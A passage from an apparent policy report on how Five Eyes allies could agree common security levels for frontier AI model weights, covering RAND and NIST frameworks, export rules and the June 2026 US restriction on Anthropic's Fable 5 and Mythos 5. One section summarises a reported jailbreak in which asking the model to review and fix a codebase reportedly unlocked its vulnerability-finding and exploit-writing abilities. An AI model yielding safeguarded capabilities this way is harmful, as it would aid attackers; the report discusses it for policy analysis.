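Someone who cannot steal a model may still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year, so a stolen technique could save a rival a lot of time and money.

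They propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Of the 44 methods of attack they count, those that depend on people rather than computers scored as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. An employee can give away an idea in a conference talk or a chat with a friend. A limit on outgoing data would not help, because some ideas fit in a few lines of code.

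The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend good business practice. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and starts an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 could involve isolated buildings, vetting to government standards and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these steps may be impossible without government help.

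A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the ideas. But it can't protect the ideas without adequately protecting the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not decide which ideas deserve protection. Allies would find it hard to agree on which ones do, because their researchers move between companies and publish together. The codeword system for signals intelligence faced a similar problem, and its managers kept lists of everyone they had briefed. An AI company could keep such a list for one secret project, but not for every useful idea its researchers know. Common levels for weights therefore look much more practical than common levels for ideas.

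### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US government is also writing guidance. In 2026, NIST released an initial draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the draft as voluntary but likely to influence government contracts. The draft covers the computers, software and storage used for AI. It leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related initiative, so it omits much of what SL4 and SL5 require.

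Its recommendations include checking users and devices continuously, giving each only the access it needs, building trust into hardware, using confidential computing and requiring human approval before a model goes into service. It divides responsibility among data centre operators, their customers and model owners, with most emphasis on operators. This division matters because a developer that rents computers cannot secure them alone.

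NIST and the SL5 task force also approach training across several sites differently. NIST's draft recognises that it is efficient but warns that attackers may intercept the connections between sites. The SL5 draft forbids direct connections between enclaves and accepts that this may make such training impractical. The difference is reasonable, since most data centres do not need to resist a billion-dollar operation.

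In a separate project, NIST is writing SP 800-53 overlays for AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their terminology. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including one for developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. By 20 October it had announced a concept paper and an annotated outline, but no finished overlay.

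The outline NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify rather than generate text. It assumes an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls, while the SL5 draft starts from the much stricter IL6. NIST may choose a different starting point for developers, but for now an American company could follow NIST's overlay and still be far from SL5.

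RAND's SL3 controls, the SL5 draft and NIST's overlays all use the SP 800-53 catalogue, so a developer can compare them control by control and reuse evidence from one assessment in another. The shared catalogue also gives the United States considerable influence over how its allies describe weight security, even though NIST's overlays are voluntary.

### What developers have promised, and who checks

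AI companies began to make security commitments before RAND finished its scale. RAND cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, both since revised. These policies commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. When RAND reviewed such policies in 2024, some named the attackers that a model should be protected from, but none had a concrete plan for the security measures. RAND offered its benchmarks partly to fill that gap.

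Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow many of the practices in ISL1 and ISL2. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5. On the present path, the task force expects AI research to become automated before laboratories reach that level. It exists to promote SL5, so it has some interest in stressing the gap, but RAND also considered the level out of reach in 2024.

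Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, as did a former head of security at Google DeepMind. Their help shows that people inside these companies take attacks by states seriously, but it does not commit the companies to anything. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

A company's claim to meet a level can also be hard to interpret. "SL3" might mean that the company's managers believe they could stop a criminal gang, that the company has adopted the measures in RAND's 2024 benchmark, or that it has adopted all 262 controls from 2026. An inspector could check the last two against a list, but the first is a prediction about attacks.

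On RAND's scale, SL2 includes mandatory external reviews, and SL3 adds attacks by an expert outside team with access to the system's design and code. The developer normally hires these testers and decides what they may examine, so it could truthfully advertise an independent test that left out, for example, the data centre where it rents extra computers. Buyers of certified products face the same problem when a vendor defines the scope of the evaluation too narrowly.

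*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticizes the fact that companies police themselves and that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. It argues for regulation that would place independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on American bank and nuclear supervision. The security-level scales also leave companies to police themselves, since RAND offers no certificate for any level and the SL5 draft lets a company approve its own site. Until someone independent can confirm a level, an allied government that wants to rely on a developer's claim will have to ask for the test results and judge them itself.

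## Government rules that mention weight security

A government could make a weight-security standard binding and decide who checks it. The United States came closest in January 2025, when it issued an export rule that set conditions for storing certain model weights abroad. It stopped enforcing the rule before companies had to comply. Three other texts mention the security of weights or models: advice from the Five Eyes cyber agencies, a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and a British code that became the basis of a European standard.

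| Instrument | Who must follow it | Protection it asks for | Who checks | Does another state's check count? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI diffusion rule | Exporters and foreign holders of certain closed weights | FedRAMP High, plus measures specific to weights | Assessors recognised by the American FedRAMP programme, every year | No provision for it | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
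| Five Eyes guidance on deploying AI | Nobody | Good practice, including isolated storage for weights | Nobody | Does not arise | Advice |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | A security goal that each company defines | The European Commission, under the AI Act | No provision for it | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding |
| British code and European standard | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts them | Baseline security for all AI systems | Nobody by default | Does not arise | Voluntary |

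### Which weights the American rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls commercial exports with military uses, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export category for model weights, 4E091. According to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the category covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

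The threshold could rise because the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. If a developer would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open-weight model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be outside the category, since a thief could download an open-weight model that was at least as good.

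The rule also left developers free to publish their weights. An American company could therefore have released its newest model publicly, even though the rule barred it from sending the same weights privately to a poorly secured data centre in Toronto.

The rule could also apply to allied laboratories' models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an online archive of AI policies, shows that the rule covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A British laboratory that trained a model in Britain on such chips might have needed American permission to send it to another country. A covered model would have remained under the rule after further training.

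### How an Australian company would have qualified

The rule required a licence to export covered weights to any country, including allies. It also listed 19 favoured places, including all five Five Eyes states. The other 14 included Germany, Japan and Taiwan, so Five Eyes members had no advantage over them. Companies from the listed places could use License Exception AIA, a standing permission for exports that met its conditions.

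The first condition of the exception was that a company have its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed place. A company with its headquarters and parent in Australia would have met this condition if it wanted to run an American laboratory's closed model in Melbourne. An Indian company with no parent in a listed place could not have used the exception, even for a data centre in Melbourne, and BIS would have started from a presumption that it should refuse the company a licence.

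The second condition was that the company receiving the weights could not be in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It could be in Melbourne, or in many countries outside the favoured list as long as the company itself came from a listed place.

The data centre also had to meet three sets of security requirements, covering the site, the AI systems and the staff. Every year, an independent assessor had to attest that the site met its requirements and make the result available to BIS. If the company met all these conditions, the American laboratory could send the weights without an individual licence. This exception required buyers of advanced chips, but not recipients of weights, to sign a certificate before delivery.

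The Australian company could also have applied to become a "universal validated end user", though it did not need this status to hold weights in Melbourne. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the status as open to firms from close allies if they met high standards of security and trust. It mainly helped companies that wanted to build data centres in many countries. Companies with the status could put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the listed places, with no more than 7% in any one country there.

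### What the data centre had to do

The site requirements started from FedRAMP High, which RAND also includes in its benchmark for SL4. The rule added nine controls from the NIST catalogue, including one that has testers try to break into the building. The server area could not have windows. The company needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

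Data centres had to treat covered weights as highly sensitive to theft, tampering and loss of access. Unlike RAND's scale, the rule specified which models needed protection. But it set only one level for all of them, and it selected them mostly by the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to the harm a thief could do.

The staff rules were much less strict than those for a security clearance. The company had to plan how it would vet everyone with access and run a programme against insider threats. It was supposed to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra checks.

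Nationality mattered less under the diffusion rule than it does for secret documents. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. The rule waived this for permanent employees of companies from the listed places. An Indian engineer on the Australian company's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence, though she could not have seen a secret document marked for release only to Australia and the United States.

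The company had to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. It had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, determine the outgoing data rate each one needed for its legitimate purpose, and block anything faster. If a thief could still extract the weights at that rate in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow, such as one that accepts prompts and returns answers.

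For a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each, the six-month limit is about 500,000 bits a second. The export rule was more exact here than the SL5 draft, which sets no such figure. Read literally, though, the rule applied the limit to each interface separately, so a thief who could use ten interfaces at once, each just under the limit, could copy the model in about 18 days.

The rule did not name any of RAND's levels. Its limits on outgoing data resemble measures at SL4, but it did not itself list encryption during computation, so a site could have complied without reaching SL4.

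### Trusted as a destination, but not as an inspector

The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP's management office and to have already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High. The rule had no provision for accepting the Australian Signals Directorate's approval instead. If the Melbourne site had already passed an Australian assessment for government work, the company would still have had to pay for an American one.

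In CFBLNet, by contrast, each country approves its own laboratories. American inspection would have given BIS results it could compare across 19 places, but it would have given allied governments little influence over the standard or over which assessors entered buildings on their territory. The United States did not need their agreement, because it controlled exports of the chips and many of the models.

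The condition could have spread a common standard quickly, much as allies once accepted American security rules to get access to American intelligence. But a company that adopts a standard only to keep its export permission has little reason to keep paying for it once the company no longer needs permission.

### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and with some parts from January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it had told officials not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

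*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the rule would remain legally in effect until the department completed the formal process of removing it. Many people had taken the announcement to mean that the rule was already gone. The department agreed that the text was still in the federal regulations. GAO also concluded that the decision to stop enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

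The replacement took a long time. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed the list of favoured countries and the validated end-user programme for data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

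The weight-security conditions were therefore never tested in practice, so nobody learned whether enough recognised assessors would have travelled to Melbourne or Auckland, how much compliance would have cost, or whether allied governments would have objected.

### The replacement controls computing

The new rule is about who uses American chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another destination under an arms embargo.

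The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The diffusion rule had let a customer receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence, which the White House equated with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 chips. The new rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients.

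A data centre in a Five Eyes state is not exempt from the control on remote use. If a British operator rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, the licence requirement applies, even though the chips never leave Britain. If the operator refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because the bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export regulations. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

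These controls may make it harder for a rival to train a competing model, but they do not replace the conditions for storing weights. An American laboratory that sends closed weights to Melbourne no longer has to meet the diffusion rule's security requirements. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

### Advice from all five states

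The diffusion rule would have turned Five Eyes advice into an obligation by requiring data centres to follow every best practice in the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published that April. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the agencies that worked on the guide: CISA (the American civilian cyber agency), the FBI, and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

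NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024) is a guide for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, and says it is particularly intended for high-threat environments. An allied agency running a commercial model on its own network would be an obvious reader. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment* lists "Protect model weights" among the guide's measures.

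To protect weights, the guide recommends making interfaces harder to exploit, so that they return only the data a task needs. It also suggests hardware protection where feasible, including against signals leaking from the equipment, and storing weights in a protected vault or another tightly restricted area. These measures overlap with RAND's, but the guide does not arrange them in levels or specify which attackers they should stop.

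The guide tells organisations to "consider" its practices, and nobody has to report whether they have. This wording lets a hospital and a defence ministry use the same guide, but it would have made the American export rule difficult to audit. An assessor checking compliance with "all best practices" would have had to decide whether a company had complied if it considered hardware protection and found it infeasible.

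The guide followed joint guidelines on secure AI development, which CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led in 2023. In May 2025, several of the same agencies published further advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It mostly covers where data comes from and whether anyone has tampered with it, so it adds little on weight theft. All three documents are still advisory, and they show that the five states can agree on a public text about AI security fairly quickly when it commits none of them to inspect anyone.

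### A security goal that each company defines

None of the Five Eyes states belongs to the European Union, but the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk" and their physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the diffusion rule's starting threshold.

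Companies may show compliance by following the code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and its safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

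A company that signs the chapter must define a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The company must then choose measures that meet the goal.

The goal, like RAND's scale, defines security by the attackers it must withstand. Its compulsory part is closest to SL3, which covers criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders. The third draft of the code, from March 2025, explicitly made SL3 or its equivalent the minimum. The final version dropped the reference to RAND and left the company to describe the attackers itself.

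A company can more easily adapt its own description to a new threat, but outsiders will find it harder to compare companies. One signatory might decide that its models would attract only criminals, while another might prepare for a foreign intelligence service. Both could follow the code, and an allied agency that knew only that they had signed would not know which threat each had prepared for.

The code partly limits this freedom by referring to current practice. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says suitable measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. As security improves across the industry, the Commission could expect more from each signatory without rewriting the code. Like the diffusion rule, the code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already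 available to download.

The Commission can ask for evidence under the Act, but the code does not create a certificate for weight stores or a rule for accepting a Five Eyes government's approval. A laboratory could submit an American or British assessment as evidence. The Commission would still decide for itself whether the protection was adequate.

### From a British code to a European standard

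The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It is voluntary and covers ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models. Under the code, developers should protect weights proportionately where the weights could be confidential. The code does not define what protection would be proportionate against a foreign intelligence service.

Britain took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members come from many countries. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification that April, with 13 principles divided into 72 detailed items that a company can track, covering a system from its design to the end of its life. In December, ETSI turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

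techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from a British technology trade association, traces the standard to the British code and the joint guidelines of 2023. Advice from Five Eyes cyber agencies has therefore reached countries outside the partnership through an ordinary public standard, with no treaty and no exchange of secrets.

The standard is still voluntary. National bodies publish European standards in their own countries, and the Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025. The catalogue entry for that edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A government or a large customer could make the standard binding by requiring it in a contract.

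EN 304 223 would be a poor substitute for SL3 or SL4, because it sets a baseline for all kinds of AI systems. It could still be used alongside those levels. If allied governments all accepted it for routine matters, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, they could limit their negotiations to the extra protection that valuable weights need.

### American statutes and defence contracts

Two American laws from 2025 mention weights more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. The law prescribes no level of security, so a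 developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by committing to less in its framework.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including the weights of trained models. The department is supposed to apply the framework to its suppliers through procurement rules. The act leaves the detailed requirements to the department, and suppliers are bound once those requirements are in their contracts.

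A procurement rule would apply only to companies that want the department's business, but the department could make it as strict as it chose and have inspectors check compliance before payment. The rule could also affect allied laboratories. For example, a Canadian company that wanted to supply a model to the US military would have to meet the American requirements, which would give Canada a practical reason to ask whether its own inspection could count.

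## The June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models

Under the diffusion rule, companies from listed allied countries could have held American model weights if they met the rule's security requirements. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner, including those from allied countries, could even use two models from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It set no security standard that would have let an ally qualify.

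### Which models and people the order covered

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The Estonian news site am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block or divert sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners.

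On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The department did not publish the letter, and early accounts of it differed. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the wording that names both models. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about an action that "concerned a single AI model", according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), although their subject line named both.

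Commentators also had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but pointed to a power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick relied on two other provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

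The licence requirement went far beyond those countries. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there.

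The order therefore applied two tests, location and legal status. A New Zealander with permanent residence in California was not a foreign person, but one visiting California for a week was. An American citizen working in London was not a foreign person either, but giving them access would still have meant sending the model to a foreign destination. Neither test depended on whether the user had a security clearance or worked on an accredited network.

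Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rule, so the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### What Britain asked for

None of the Five Eyes states was exempt. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies, according to a New York Post report copied on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An American official told the newspaper that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who expected any relaxation to apply globally.

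Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing agency, had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also covered cyber defenders from partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, which is plausible because Mythos 5 was meant for people who find and fix security flaws. Those affected could still use Anthropic's older models.

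The restriction also affected companies. Legion, an American firm that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the shutdown had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He also cited a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. British chips would help only if Britain also had a capable model to run on them. Around this time, a group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model.

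### The government's concern about Fable's safeguards

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

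Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe something more serious, a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the milder account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). S&P Global reports that Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, told members of Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

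If a jailbreak was the main concern, a security level for model weights would not have resolved it, because a jailbreak only requires typing requests into the ordinary service. A British agency that wanted to reassure Washington would have had to explain who its users were, how it recorded their requests and how quickly it could cut off someone who misused the model.

### Using a model without receiving its weights

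The customers who lost access had never held the models' weights. The dispute was about use of the models, although the letter's ban on exporting them was broad enough to also cover a transfer of weights.

The legal basis for the restriction was uncertain because BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that authority.

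The Harvard Law Review essay considers that the Commerce Department might defend its position by arguing that access to a model gives away some of the technology. A rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. But the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay doubts that the mere possibility of distillation should count for more.

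### How access returned

The Commerce Department relaxed the restriction in two steps.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign destination and foreign person | Same requirement |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees | Licence still required |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

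For the first step, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners", which he listed in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026) adds that they included government agencies. Access therefore depended more on whether the user's employer was listed than on the user's nationality. An Australian employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but an Australian government analyst doing similar work could not.

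On the same day, at the US government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's customers, like Anthropic's, thus depended on the government's approval.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic committed in return to proactively detect and address security risks, among other things. None of the reported terms required anything of an allied government. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

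Allied access to Mythos 5 was less certain, because Anthropic had never offered that model to the public. Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models. Once the licence requirement ended, Anthropic could legally serve a British agency, but the agency was not guaranteed access to Mythos.

### What the ministers agreed in Sydney

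The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity. The United States joined this commitment less than two months after lifting the restriction.

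The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national exercises on AI risks. They did not announce agreed criteria. The communiqué does not mention security levels for weights, define "timely", or promise allies notice before a future restriction. The Commerce Department issued the June order, so the home affairs and security ministers who made the commitment did not control the power used to cut off access.

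### New limits on British testing

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations first. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, reports that AISI did not get to test the model before release. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it, though this was unconfirmed. AISI had received early access to OpenAI's Astra model the same month. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to leading models.

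Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to ensure the models were secure before partners received them. The British government played down the effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

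The request could delay British tests without ending them, and how long would depend on the American review. If AISI received a model just before its release, it would have little time to find flaws that the developer could still fix. Britain would also rely on an American review whose methods and results it might not see.

### Would an agreed standard have protected allies?

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared benchmarks on who gets access to frontier models, how and when. It objects that developers and governments now set these terms case by case, often using criteria that outsiders cannot see or challenge. For example, an executive order of 2 June provides for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before anyone else. RUSI thinks a common standard would also help developers, who otherwise must each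 negotiate with Washington.

With such a standard, Starmer could have named British agencies that met its conditions instead of asking for a favour. Washington could still have refused, but would have found it harder to do so without giving a reason. American senators also raised a commercial concern in August. They warned that if access could stop without notice under non-public requirements, allies might doubt whether American systems would be available when needed, which would create an opening for Chinese developers (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

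The events of June more strongly support the view that a standard would not bind Washington. The executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, as Spencer Fane (2026) notes, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days later. The three advisory opinions on remote access were still on BIS's website at the time. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had also tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model. Even when Lutnick relaxed the rules on 26 June, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

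A standard might have made more difference once officials began choosing who would get Mythos 5 back. They had to decide which organisations had appropriate safeguards, and agreed criteria would have given allied agencies a way to apply for access. When the United States cut off Australia's access to secrets in 1948, Australia could work towards regaining it by building a security service. Britain had no comparable step to take in June 2026, because the reported conditions for restoring access were for Anthropic to meet. An ally seeking protection from another sudden cut-off would need both a standard to meet and a US commitment on exemptions, or at least on notice.

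## Three possible designs for common weight-security levels

An ally that wants to hold an American model's weights has no agreed way to show that it can protect them. The five governments could create one by agreeing on a shared vocabulary, by recognising each other's assessments at a middle level such as SL3, or by jointly accrediting a few sites at SL4 or SL5. These designs were constructed for this report and are not government plans. They combine arrangements the partners already use with published proposals, most of which concern only the United States.

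| | Shared vocabulary | Mutual recognition at SL3 | Joint accreditation at SL4 or SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The five national cyber agencies, as public definitions | A joint committee, as one public list of controls and tests | A joint board, with some requirements kept secret |
| Who inspects | Nobody, unless a buyer asks | Assessors licensed by the country where the site is | A team from every government with weights or users at the site |
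| What a certificate permits | No certificate, only a declaration in a common form | The site may hold models that need SL3, without a second inspection | A named site may hold named models for named users |
| After a breach | The owner follows national law and reports in common terms | The national authority suspends the certificate and warns the partners | Any participating government can stop the site, and the board investigates |

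### A shared vocabulary

The five cyber agencies would publish one set of definitions and a standard form for security claims. A developer that claimed SL3 would have to state which list of controls it had used, which sites held copies of the weights, and who had checked its security and when. Because RAND's levels do not measure harm, the form would need a separate entry for what a thief could do with the model. A British official could then tell whether an SL3 claim was based on tests of 262 controls or on the opinion of the developer's managers.

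The agencies are used to writing joint documents. Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026) records a joint statement on the dangers of AI dated 22 June, when the United States was still withholding Anthropic's newest models from the other four countries. A dispute over access therefore need not stop the five countries from agreeing on a text.

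*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) makes a similar proposal for the outside specialists who test AI models. It reports that developers grant access case by case, and that countries and companies describe that access in different terms. It recommends early coordination, before European, British and other rules set different definitions.

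Two countries could also start without the rest. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026), ministers committed to work together on AI security science and testing methods, partly through a recently signed memorandum. The statement does not mention weights, but officials could add common definitions of weight-security levels to that work. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an earlier agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff.

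A shared vocabulary would take little work to create, but an owner's declaration of its security level would not entitle an ally to anything. After a theft, the owner would correct its declaration, and there would be no certificate for an authority to suspend. Shared terms can also mislead officials, as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE did when British departments handled information with that marking differently.

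### Recognising SL3 assessments

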